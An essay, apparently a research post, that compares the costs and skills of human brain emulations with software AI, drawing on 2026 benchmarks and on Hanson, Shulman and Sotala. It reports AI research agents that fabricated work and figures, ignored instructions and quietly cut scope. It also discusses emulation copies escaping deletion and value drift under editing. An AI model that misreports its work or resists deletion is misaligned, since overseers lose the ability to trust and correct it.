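These timings hold only if every chip runs at its full rated speed, and large brain simulations haven't come close to that. The Fudan University simulation used much simpler neurons and still ran at least 65 times slower than real time. Its programmers also cut the synapses to about 600 per neuron, which Schons describes as five to ten times fewer than in a real brain. At $2 per processor-hour, its 14,000 processors would have cost at least $1.8 million for an hour of simulated time. The Fudan processors weren't necessarily comparable to H100s, and the software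 was built for research, so better engineering would surely lower the cost. But the $40,000 estimate already depends on cutting the cost of the Fudan run at least 45-fold while using a more complicated model.

### How much detail the brain needs

The most important assumption is the level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that a faithful model might need hundreds of compartments per neuron instead of five. With 500, the neurons alone would need 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or about 230,000 chips, even if each chip doubled its speed by using lower-precision numbers. The arithmetic would again require more chips than the memory would, and an hour would cost $460,000. The reference model also omits the brain's non-neuronal cells and the chemicals that adjust whole groups of neurons at once.

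Matching the brain might also take far less computing power. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating the requirement. He gave most weight to modelling the brain's mechanisms in just enough detail to perform the same tasks, which suggested 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Another approach starts with the computing power that existing systems use to do roughly the job of one part of the brain, such as the retina, and scales it up to the whole brain. A third calculates an upper limit from the brain's energy supply and the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit of information.

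Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's abilities, which would take about 15 H100s at a total of $30 an hour. His plausible range runs from a fraction of one chip to about 1,500 chips, or $3,000 an hour. He gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required, which would take about 15 million H100s.

| Assumption | H100 chips | Cost per hour at $2 a chip |
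|---|---|---|
| Detailed model, every synapse at every step, limited by memory speed | 900,000 | $1.8 million |
| The same, counting arithmetic alone | 209,000 | $418,000 |
| Active synapses only, with long-term learning and shorter numbers | 40,000 | $80,000 |
| The same, with about 40% of synapses deleted | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| The same, with about 70% of synapses deleted | 10,000 | $20,000 |
| Carlsmith's central estimate, arithmetic alone | 15 | $30 |

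The last row covers only arithmetic, so it isn't a possible price for the judge. Carlsmith assumed plentiful memory and communication to isolate the arithmetic. But 15 H100s hold only 1.2 terabytes, about a three-thousandth of the 3.5 petabytes needed for her synapses. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* uses 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and about one petabyte of memory per brain. At those figures, the arithmetic would take about 150 H100s and the memory 12,500. The paper describes its unit as a yardstick and says that this much computing wouldn't by itself reproduce a mind.

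Carlsmith was also estimating something different, the computing power a machine would need to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. Such a machine wouldn't need the judge's memories or her way of weighing a witness. Software AI could meet his standard without copying a brain, so if his low estimate is right, software AI would probably benefit first. An emulation would benefit only if someone could shrink it to run on that much computing power, perhaps by distillation, without losing the person.

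### What software AI charges now

Companies sell access to language models by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. Willison (2026), whose weblog tracks these prices, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 both cost $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. Each is 20% cheaper than its predecessor. A 2,000-word memo is about 3,000 tokens, so writing one costs about 12 cents.

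If a model reads a 200,000-token case file and writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning and drafts to produce a ruling, the tokens cost $3.60. If the judge's emulation needs eight hours of thought for the same case, it costs $320,000 at normal speed, or $64,000 at five times normal speed. This comparison favours the software, because tokens cost the same whether or not the text is good. A client who had to throw away nine rulings out of ten would pay $36 for each usable one, plus the cost of a lawyer's time to identify it.

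A fairer comparison is the cost of completed work. METR, a research organisation, measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long those tasks take skilled people. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) uses METR's data to calculate what agents cost for an hour's worth of human software engineering. At their most economical, they ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer.

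Agents became much more expensive as they approached the limit of what they could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. On tasks of an hour and a half, the limit of its range, o3 cost $350 an hour and failed half the time, so a successful hour cost about $700. Ord suspected that the figures for OpenAI's models were several times too high, because METR had estimated their prices. Newer models have replaced all of these, but the rise in cost near an agent's limit probably matters more than the particular prices.

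If it holds, the emulation's disadvantage depends heavily on the job. The gap in the LessWrong essay is about a million to one for writing a memo, which software does easily. An hour of the judge's thought would cost 11 to 57 times as much as the $700 for a successful hour of work at the edge of an agent's ability. That gap is still large, but better engineering could conceivably close it. Software's price is irrelevant for jobs it can't do at all.

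### Competing for the same chips

Better-value chips won't necessarily make emulations affordable. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that AI chips have improved by about 30% a year in computing power per dollar. At that rate, a 200-fold improvement would take about 20 years. It might take longer for emulations, because they need memory more than arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues compare a leading supercomputer from 2004 with one from 2024 and find that processing power grew about 42,400-fold but memory only 540-fold.

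Cheaper chips also make software AI cheaper. If better chips cut the judge's hourly cost from $40,000 to $4,000, they might also cut the cost of her competitor's ruling from $3.60 to 36 cents. To compete better with software AI, emulations need savings that apply only to them, such as a better way to store synapses.

Better hardware does not guarantee lower rents either. Epoch AI found that the price of a GPU-hour rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and named Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely causes. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent xAI's Colossus 1 and part of a second data centre. Colossus 1 by then had the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, enough to run about 15 emulations. To outbid Anthropic, each emulation would have to earn up to $1 billion a year, or somewhat less after subtracting the rent for the second data centre.

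The opportunity cost of an emulation is the income its chips could have earned doing something else. The essay estimates that one running copy of a leading model takes 8 to 16 H100s, so the judge's 20,000 chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies. If future models need 100 chips each, the same chips could still run 200 copies. The owner would run the judge only if she earned more than all those copies together.

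Matching a human wage therefore wouldn't be enough. If engineers somehow fitted the judge onto 100 chips, she would cost $200 an hour, the same as a living professional. Those chips could instead run at least six copies of a language model. If each copy earned $50 an hour after other expenses, the owner would make at least $300 an hour by switching her off and running the software.

Software might do all of a living lawyer's work better and more cheaply, but nobody can use her brain to run the software instead. She can still take whatever work is left, as long as she can live on the wage. An emulation runs on chips that its owner can put to another use almost immediately, so every hour it has to earn at least as much as the chips would earn elsewhere.

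There wouldn't be many emulations in any case. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to 12 to 16 million H100s were running at the end of 2025. If each emulation needs 20,000 H100s, all of these chips together could run 600 to 800 emulations, and 1% of them could run six to eight. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects a stock of 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027, enough for 5,000 emulations. These counts are probably too high, because "H100-equivalent" measures a chip's processing speed and the emulations would run out of memory first.

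Electricity would be another limit. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that chips equivalent to 15 million H100s need over 10 gigawatts of power. At that rate, one emulation would use about 13 megawatts, while a living brain runs on roughly 20 watts.

The judge wouldn't have to run all the time. Between cases, her owner could copy her 3.5 petabytes to ordinary cloud storage. At the essay's price of $20 per terabyte per month, that would cost $70,000 a month, less than the cost of running her for two hours. A case that took 100 hours of her thought would cost $4 million at normal speed. Hardly any dispute would justify that, but two companies fighting over several billion dollars might pay it if she were the only judge they both trusted.

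## Judgement and other skills

The two companies trust the judge, and they would have a second reason to pay for her emulation if it decided their case better than software could. Judgement means deciding well when the goal is unclear, the evidence is incomplete and feedback comes late or never. Suppose the dispute depends on whether a supplier acted "in good faith". The contract doesn't define the phrase, two witnesses have forgotten what happened, and the judge may never find out whether she got it right. Adding up the damages is also a skill, but it takes little judgement because anyone can check the total right away.

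An unaltered emulation can be no better at any skill than the person it copies. Because the scan kills, the best person willing to undergo it is probably not the best person alive. Running the emulation at five times normal speed would give it longer to think before a deadline, but a living person could get the same benefit from a later deadline. Software AI isn't limited to the abilities of the person scanned, so an emulation will have an advantage only in skills where software is still worse than that person when the emulation first runs. In Schons's optimistic forecast, that happens in the late 2040s, or sooner if AGI arrives first and speeds up the work.

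Tests from 2026 can't establish what software will be able to do by the time brain emulations exist, but they show where it has already caught up with people. Software has done best on tasks where the right answer is soon known, and judgement is needed in nearly the opposite conditions.

### Forecasting

Forecasting calls for judgement, but it is easier to test than a judge's rulings because events eventually show who was right. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hundreds of entrants in this online contest forecast the answers to questions such as whether an American state would restrict new data centres, and earned the most points by staying closest to the truth for longest. AIs also took second and fifth place. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that one man in Texas built the winning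 bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

The people who enter the cup aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, so winning it proves little about the best person an emulation could copy. Metaculus also works with a select group of "Pro" forecasters, and in February it projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027 (Metaculus, 2026). In a test that spring, ten Pros and a team of leading bots answered the same 99 questions. Metaculus hid the Pros' answers from the bots and pooled each side's forecasts. The bots lost by 1.25 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 4.87 to a win of 2.37. They had lost the previous contest, in the second quarter of 2025, by about 20 points.

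The Pros did much better individually, and nine of the ten finished above every bot. An emulation of one of those nine would have been the best single forecaster in the contest, or close to it. But combining several bots costs very little, and the combined bots were about as good as the combined Pros.

Software may not need better judgement to catch up with an emulation. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a newsletter post by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, still rates AI's judgement below people's, because AI lacks the feel people get from living for how things usually go. But the author has come to think that human forecasters often use judgement in place of research they have no time to do. An AI can do a week of the author's research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's agent read Amharic election results in PDFs from Ethiopia's electoral board.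 An emulation running at five times normal speed would still need a full working day to do a week's research. A job that depends on judgement today may stop depending on it once research becomes fast enough, and the emulation would then lose its advantage.

People may still be better than AI at some kinds of forecast. One is the conditional forecast, which estimates what will happen if someone takes a certain step. Most decisions need this kind. When a company asks a judge to freeze a rival's assets before trial, she has to estimate what will happen if she does and if she doesn't, but she will see only one of those outcomes. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a test that the Forecasting Research Institute ran about a year earlier, in which AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to the blogger expected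 gradual improvement and thought AI was still worse than the best human forecasters. A forecaster at the startup Mantic told Hindustan Times that people are still ahead on forecasts over several years, but good AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough to test this properly.

### Persuasion

Persuasion matters more for advocates than for judges, and software is clearly ahead of people at it in written conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rate it again. The strongest human group was 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000.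 The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved slightly, to 9.7 points, but still finished 4.1 points behind the AI. Across the first two experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues made 318 estimates for individual human persuaders, and none was higher than the AI average, so copying the best persuader in the group would not have been enough to beat the AI.

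The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters averaged 54 words in 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Speed could therefore help an emulation more here than in most skills. At five times normal speed, a debater's emulation could write a 294-word reply in about 100 seconds instead of nearly nine minutes. That might close part of the gap, though the emulation would still be much slower than the AI. The number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, so winning this contest isn't a sign of good judgement.

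AI also beat professional fundraisers at raising money for Save the Children. People who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than people who had chatted about something neutral, while people who had talked to the fundraisers gave 7 pence more. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The difference in donations had also disappeared.

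All the persuaders were strangers communicating by text, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the result may not hold for people the audience already knows and trusts. The study therefore didn't test most of the judge's persuasive power, which comes from her record.

### Choosing what to research

A head of research has to decide which problems are worth years of work and which experiments to run first, a skill researchers call taste. Two recent tests of taste had opposite results, probably because they measured different parts of it.

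*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares how well AI models and human experts choose experiments. It uses eight AI research problems, such as selecting data to train a language model. Each contestant describes experiments in words, and a separate AI writes and runs the code, so programming skill doesn't affect the result. Everyone gets up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 GPU. The 24 experts included people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the best expert attempt at each problem is the standard. *TasteVal* then compares how much computing each contestant used to reach the same score. A model that needs 20 hours to match an expert's 40-hour result has a multiplier of 2.

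The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have doubled only about every 15 months, so the recent gains have been more in how quickly models reach a good result than in how good their final result is. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately used problems with quick feedback and easily verified answers. They also supplied the problems, whereas a head of research has to find her own.

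*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested that earlier choice by comparing more than 90,000 proposals from AI agents with the papers that people published in 2026. The agents were given the research literature in four fields up to the end of 2025. The human papers matched one another on only about 10% to 14% of the details compared, and the AI proposals matched them on roughly 2%, or 18% of the human level. The agents often found the same general topics as people but seldom the same concrete methods.

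An original proposal would score badly on this measure, so Zhong and colleagues checked whether low scores reflected originality. They had experts rate proposals and papers without telling them which were which, and the proposals that matched no human paper received the lowest ratings. A fairer criticism is that at least four of the six models were older or cheaper ones, such as Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku 4.5. A leading model might do better, although the newer models in the test matched fewer human ideas than the older ones.

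Two AI reviewers reached a similar verdict in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), where agents chose their own questions and wrote five papers. They gave the papers average marks of 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5 for correctness but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. In 19 of 20 reviews, they judged the main answer partly predictable from the study's design, and an experiment with a predictable answer is easy to get right but has little value.

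Cheap copies don't seem to make up for an agent's lack of taste. In IdeaTaste, the agents' score levelled off far below the human score, even with up to 17 times as many agents. *rTaste* (2026), which tests the small experiments that agents propose after reading a new paper, found that a team of agents did not, on average, propose measurably better experiments than a single agent using the same model. If a company needs one person with good taste more than it needs a thousand AI assistants, an emulation's price matters less. But a living head of research can direct the same assistants for far less money, so to be worth its price, the emulation would have to copy someone the company can't hire.

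### Long projects and following instructions

On a long project, a bad choice in the first week can waste all the work that follows. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished research papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credit for graphics processors. The papers' original authors graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission and gave it 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

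Nearly all the collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand predicted endless technical errors, but the agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every fault themselves. They failed on judgement. Their first ideas resembled those of the original authors, but they abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the experiments. Both agents had enough time to do more and finished with over half of the model budget unspent.

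Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Stronger models have appeared since, although a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used some of the newer models. Ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to published or forthcoming papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents wrote 135 papers, and none met every condition. Of these, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they reported work the agent had never done or figures that its own records contradicted.

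GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. GPT-6 Astra was also the grader, which makes its lead hard to interpret. The check is a strict list of conditions, and human scientists might miss one too under the same rules. But the agents could read every condition before they started, so they can't have failed for lack of information.

AI companies report better results from their own laboratories. OpenAI claimed in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the smaller model's 81-page technical document doesn't mention this. Even if the claim is accurate, training a model to do better on known tests is more like TasteVal's problems than open-ended research.

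Assessing finished research is a separate skill, and the evidence on how well AI does it is mixed. AI reviewers found many of the same faults in the agents' papers as the human graders did, but they listed the fatal faults alongside trivial ones. Both papers were bad, so the test can't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one. Human experts aren't a very consistent standard for comparison. When a leading AI conference had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Kirgis and colleagues report that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review.

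The agents also failed to follow some instructions. Those in the two-paper study ignored rules about how long to explore and how often to seek reviews, and both ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, which would have meant automatic rejection. Many of the agents that Lee and colleagues tested quietly reduced the scope of the work. In TasteVal's more tightly defined tasks, by contrast, an automated auditor found no cheating in the leading models' final submissions. A faithful emulation should follow instructions about as well as the original person did. That would be a strength in a judge who had spent thirty years applying rules of procedure, but some brilliant researchers are not known for following instructions.

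### Learning a new job

After the economics website Econlib published a review of Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, a reader commented to ask why anyone would keep an emulation running after it finished its task. Hanson replied there that workers in many jobs learn useful things over time about customers, tools and suppliers. A judge in a long case similarly learns which expert exaggerates and which lawyer needs a firm deadline.

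None of these tests reveals much about that skill. The longest project lasted six days, but a new employee may take months to become useful. Forecasting companies do help their bots learn from mistakes by wiping a bot's memory and running it again on old questions. This works because they have many old questions with known answers, which are rarely available in a new job.

In principle a faithful emulation should be strong here, and this may be the skill in which it has its best chance against software, since it keeps the person's way of learning. But this skill is also the one most likely to go wrong in the copying, because it depends on getting the update rules right. If they are slightly wrong, the judge's emulation could handle a case well in its first week and have drawn the wrong lessons from it by the third month.

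### Hanson's toolkit and the limits of the brain

Hanson has a more general reason to expect human minds to stay useful. In *Ems Give Longer Human Legacy*, he compares them to an established software framework such as Microsoft's in 1990. Human minds contain the most powerful known set of tools for both social and technical tasks, and people understand these tools too poorly to extract them and rebuild them in software. Human arrangements for communication, trade and politics also suit human minds, and a new kind of mind has to work within them.

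Hanson acknowledged that ordinary software was improving faster, and that software sometimes takes over a human task while the reverse almost never happens. His prediction of long-lasting human influence also assumes that emulations arrive before software has displaced most workers. If software displaces them first, engineers will borrow what they understand of the brain, and by the time they understand more, they may have invested too heavily in other designs to switch. Software is now more likely to come first, so even on Hanson's account the toolkit loses much of its advantage.

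Hanson was writing in about 2016, before large language models. These models have learned much of the toolkit from human writing, without anyone taking a brain apart. They also fit human institutions far better than the software he had in mind. A language model can read a contract or answer a letter, so a law firm can use one without reorganizing first.

The opposing argument is that thinking could be done far more efficiently than the brain does it. Evolution had to build the brain from living cells that signal with chemicals, and could use only the learning methods that such cells can carry out. Much of the brain's computation also goes to tasks other than abstract thought, such as moving the body and processing vision. An emulation has to run all of this to get the part that weighs evidence. Carlsmith's central estimate of the computing power needed, though uncertain, is 14,000 times lower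 than the detailed brain model's, which suggests that a better design could do the same thinking with much less.

How much this matters depends on whether judgement can be separated from the rest of the brain. Another reader on Econlib suggested keeping an emulation's intellect and removing its self-awareness. Hanson answered that nobody knows of a part responsible for self-awareness that could be removed while the rest kept working. The reader replied that anyone able to emulate a brain would surely understand it much better than people do now. Hanson's answer seems stronger, because the point of emulation is to copy a brain without first understanding how it thinks.

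But his answer only explains why an emulation can't easily get rid of its waste, not why software would need the same parts. The judge may need a sense of shame to resist a flattering lawyer, but software might reach an equally good ruling without one. The efficiency argument shows only that such software is possible, and the research tests suggest that nobody has built it for some kinds of judgement.

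### Comparing a person, an emulation and an AI

In late 2026, the best people are probably still better than AI at choosing what to work on, recovering from a bad start to a long project, and predicting the effects of a decision. They may also be better at learning a job over months, though the evidence for this is thin. These advantages seem unlikely to last until the 2040s. Forecasting bots closed most of a 20-point gap with professional forecasters in about a year. If emulations instead arrive a year after AGI, software will by definition already be able to do nearly all cognitive work. An unaltered emulation's best chance of being more skilled than software is for AI progress to stop early, either because researchers run out of ideas or because governments stop it.

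If that happened, someone would need a fair way to compare the judge, her emulation and the software. They could use private disputes with unpublished outcomes, as Kirgis and colleagues did with research papers, so that the software couldn't have read the answers. They could also give every contestant the same AI clerk to search the files and draft the text, much as Jaffe and Sherburn gave everyone the same programmer.

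Comparing the judge with her own copy is harder. She dies in the scan, so the two can't compete directly, and the copy would remember any case she had already decided. The organisers could split a pool of cases at random, have her decide half before the scan, and give the other half to the emulation. Several living judges and the software would decide all the cases, which would show whether one half was harder. The organisers should also give her a few of her old cases again, with the names and details changed. If she contradicts herself in one case out of ten, nobody should expect her emulation to agree with her in more than nine out of ten.

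The emulation has a chance if it and the software get equal time, but with equal money, the software could work through the case thousands of times for each hour the emulation spends on it. A fair test would report both results. It would also include a living judge with full use of AI, since she is the alternative a client could most easily hire. Jaffe and Sherburn barred their experts from using AI to design experiments, which was reasonable for isolating a skill, but most people would now use AI to do the job.

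Finally, the rulings would be hard to grade. Scoring each one by how closely it resembles those of respected judges would favour the emulation, just as IdeaTaste's matching score favours proposals that resemble human research. Blind panels of experts would be better, but the organisers would need several because expert committees often disagree. The best evidence would be what happened afterwards, such as whether a settlement held or a company survived the order against it, but that could take five years. The emulation's score would still apply then if nobody had altered it, but clients would be using newer software that had never taken the test.

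## Copying, selecting, editing and compressing emulations

An unaltered emulation of the judge would be no better at her job than she was, and at normal speed an hour of its thought would cost 200 times what a living professional charges. Its owner could try to improve on this by running many copies, keeping the copies that perform best, changing the emulated brain, or training a smaller network to imitate it. All four can make the emulation less like the woman the companies trusted, though copying changes it least.

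### Copying one trained expert

Raising and training a judge takes half a lifetime. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) cites an American estimate that raising a child to 18 costs $216,000 to $252,000, which doesn't include law school or thirty years of practice. Once the judge is software, her owner can copy her like a file, and every copy starts work knowing what she knew.

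Every copy also needs its own 20,000 chips, so copying doesn't lower the $40,000 hourly rent for each one, but it can finish a case sooner. Sotala quotes Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. When n processors share a fraction f of a job, the job finishes 1/((1 − f) + f/n) times as fast. The same arithmetic applies to copies of a person. Suppose a case takes 100 hours of the judge's thought, and copies can share 90 of them. Ten copies would finish in 19 hours, about five times as fast. However many copies there were, the case would take at least the ten hours that one mind has to do alone. The bill would still be $4 million, because the total amount of thinking is the same.

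Each copy would know only its own share of the evidence. Sotala mentions joining emulated brains so that they exchange thoughts directly, but nobody knows how to do this, and the copies would have to write one another reports. Ten copies of the judge would also lack the variety of a panel of ten judges, because if she tends to believe confident witnesses, all the copies will too.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggested a way to get more work out of each rented hour. The owner regularly saves the emulation's state and picks the save from when she was most productive. For each short task, the owner starts a copy from that save, lets it do the task, deletes it and gives the chips to a fresh copy. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. For longer tasks, the owner would let her read the file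 first and then save her state again.

Much of that gain would only offset the cost of sleep, which the $40,000 doesn't include. A faithful emulation has to sleep, because sleep helps brains store memories, and its chips cost the same while it sleeps. If the judge worked eight hours in every 24, each working hour would cost $120,000. Snapshots could bring this back to $40,000, or somewhat less if a fresh judge works faster than a tired one.

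Snapshots also work poorly for long trials. A copy that lasts an hour can decide whether to admit a document, but it can't form a view of a witness over three weeks. A copy made from a snapshot at the end of those weeks would remember the testimony, but it would also be tired unless the owner had let the emulation rest before taking the snapshot.

Sotala's survey lists the advantages any digital mind might have over a biological one: better hardware, the ability to improve itself, easier co-operation, and freedom from some human handicaps. He discussed emulations and software AI together, and most of the advantages apply to both. The table compares emulations with software AI on his main points and adds the 2026 cost estimates.

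| Advantage over people | Emulation | Software AI |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient use of hardware | Has to run nearly everything a brain does | Can use any method that works |
| Copying | About 20,000 chips per copy | About 8 to 16 chips per copy |
| No boredom or fatigue | Needs fresh copies or editing | Designers can leave them out |
| Fewer human biases | Needs editing | May never have them, though language models pick some up from human writing |
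| Co-operation between copies | No better than between people, unless the copies share aims | Designers may be able to leave out self-interest |
| Understanding people | Has a human mind to start from | Has to learn it |
| Owning property | The law might treat it as the original person | Earns money for its owner |

Emulations might lead only in the last two rows. Language models have learned from human writing, which has narrowed the lead in understanding people, and the lead in property depends on lawmakers. Sotala also expected software AI to be easier to improve, because its designers could build it to be understood. Language models don't fit that prediction well, since their skills come from training and nobody can understand those skills by reading the code. But their developers can train a new version and test it cheaply on thousands of tasks, while an emulation's owner starts with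 a brain that nobody designed.

The size of a mind also affects who can copy it. Sotala calculated that a mind needing 10¹³ FLOP/s could spread to about 12,000 copies on hacked home computers, if those computers were a hundred times as powerful as those of 2012. The judge needs thousands of closely connected chips, so neither she nor a thief could spread copies of her across home computers in this way.

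### Selecting copies that accept deletion

Shulman's snapshot method requires copies that don't mind being deleted, because a copy that wanted to go on living would have good reason to spend its hour trying to escape. Shulman therefore expected owners to prefer emulations that accept deletion, and competition to favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members will each sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

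Some people already hold views that would let them join a group of copies whose members accept deletion. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that what matters in survival is the continuation of a person's memories and character, whoever has them. On such a view, replacing a copy with one from the night before might be no worse than forgetting an evening. Shulman cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. The survey didn't cover a copy that dies while other copies of the same person live on. Someone can accept deletion without any theory of identity, as a soldier accepts the risk of death for her country.

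Besides taking snapshots, a group like this could teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, test them, make the best one the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. It could test a copy's loyalty in staged situations, then replace each working copy with a fresh one before experience changed its values. It could also keep its best workers scarce without relying on patents, because no member would defect and sell unlimited copies of itself.

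Shulman argues that competition would price out emulations that refuse deletion. As long as an emulation earns more than its hardware costs, someone will make another copy, until wages fall to the price of the hardware. A group with even a modest productivity advantage could then outbid the others for chips. A government could forbid deleting emulations, but if economies doubled every few weeks, as some models of an emulation economy predict, a country that allowed it would soon overtake the rest. That country might also be more willing to go to war, because a superorganism could treat the loss of 90% of its members as ordinary deletion and rebuild, whereas self-interested citizens would be horrified. Shulman concludes that only some form of global government could stop the trend.

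Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are expensive to maintain and less useful than they look. Organisms and firms achieve a good deal of loyalty on a small scale, but nations and species achieve much less. As parts of a large system adapt to different conditions, their values drift apart, and finding and correcting the differences costs money. Relying on brief copies of one central emulation has another drawback. A copy that spends a year on shipping disputes becomes better at them than the original, but deleting the copy loses that skill, and there may be no way to merge it with the skill of a copy that spent the year on patents.

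Hanson also thought property, contracts and trade could deliver most of the gains. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land produced too little, without sharing values with their competitors. An emulation could agree before being copied that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can't pay for more. This would favour people who accept such terms, but he considered accepting them a much weaker demand than devotion to a group. He conceded that all the workers in some range of tasks would probably be copies of one intensively trained person, and that they would co-ordinate a little better as a result.

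Hanson seems right about scale, since Shulman's argument doesn't show why a group should keep growing once its members do very different work. The claim that contracts can replace willingness is less convincing. An owner who controls the chips can end a copy whether or not it keeps its promise, but he can't make it concentrate in its last hour, and a frightened copy working as a judge might rule badly.

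Both men also compared emulations only with other emulations, and assumed they would be cheap enough to compete with one another in large numbers. If each copy needs 20,000 chips, a million copies would need more than a thousand times as many AI chips as were running at the end of 2025. And if a modest advantage is enough to outbid a rival for chips, as Shulman reasoned, software AI with a large advantage would outbid both loyal and disloyal emulations.

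### Editing by trial and error

Teaching a copy differently still leaves it with a human brain. Shulman also suggested altering the emulation itself to mimic the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Most alterations would leave a copy impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make it more productive. The owner would keep the more productive copies, delete the failures and try again. Nobody would need to know why a change worked, just as farmers bred better cattle for centuries without knowing genetics.

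In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon likened the brain to spaghetti code, a program so tangled that changing one part disturbs many others. She argued that people could still improve emulations the way evolution improved brains, by trying variations. They could also copy a successful variation to every available computer at once, whereas a useful mutation takes many generations to spread.

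Each trial would be expensive, however. Suppose the owner runs 1,000 altered copies at five times normal speed and tests each for a week of its own time. At $8,000 per hour of thought, one round would cost about $1.3 billion. Running all the copies at once would take 20 million H100s, more than existed at the end of 2025. Evolution needed vastly more than one round. A developer of software AI can run thousands of trials for far less, so the same method improves software AI faster.

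A week is also too short to test judgement. The owner could select for speed, memory or skill at puzzles, because those results come quickly, but it might take five years to find out whether an altered judge makes wiser decisions about failing companies. Trial and error would therefore tend to improve the skills that software AI is already best at, and do little to improve her judgement, which is her best chance of beating it.

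For the same reason, her values could drift. The owner would keep any change that raises the score, including one that does so by making her less troubled by hurting people. Suppose, for illustration, that each change the owner keeps has a 2% chance of altering her values in a way the tests miss. After 50 changes, the chance that at least one has done so is 64%. Later versions would also help choose further changes, and a version that has lost some of her scruples is less likely to notice that the next has lost a few more.

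Drift can happen without an outside owner. Sotala gives the example of an emulation that removes its grief over dead friends by deluding itself that they are still alive, and then no longer wants the delusion fixed. Shulman worried more about competition. If some alteration raised productivity at a small risk of insanity, firms that refused it might go out of business, and the same would happen with the next one. A population might end up with values that earlier generations would have found worthless, even though nobody chose that result.

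The owner could slow the drift by testing each version for longer, making fewer changes, or stopping once the emulations were clever enough to look for safer methods. Sotala also mentions a mathematical proof that a change leaves a mind's goals intact, which might work for software whose goals are written down. Researchers who copied a brain without understanding it would have no description of its goals to use in such a proof. They would have to rely on testing their edits, and on rivals being willing to wait while they did so.

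Salamon and Shulman concluded that emulation is "not a stable resting point". If human researchers can eventually design AGI, emulated researchers running faster can design it sooner. A world of emulations would therefore end either in AGI or in a lasting halt to research. In the meantime, editing and competition would make the emulations less human. Salamon still thought the odds might be better if emulations came first. If the leading country were four years ahead and its emulations ran a thousand times as fast as people, they would have 4,000 years of their own time to work on safety.

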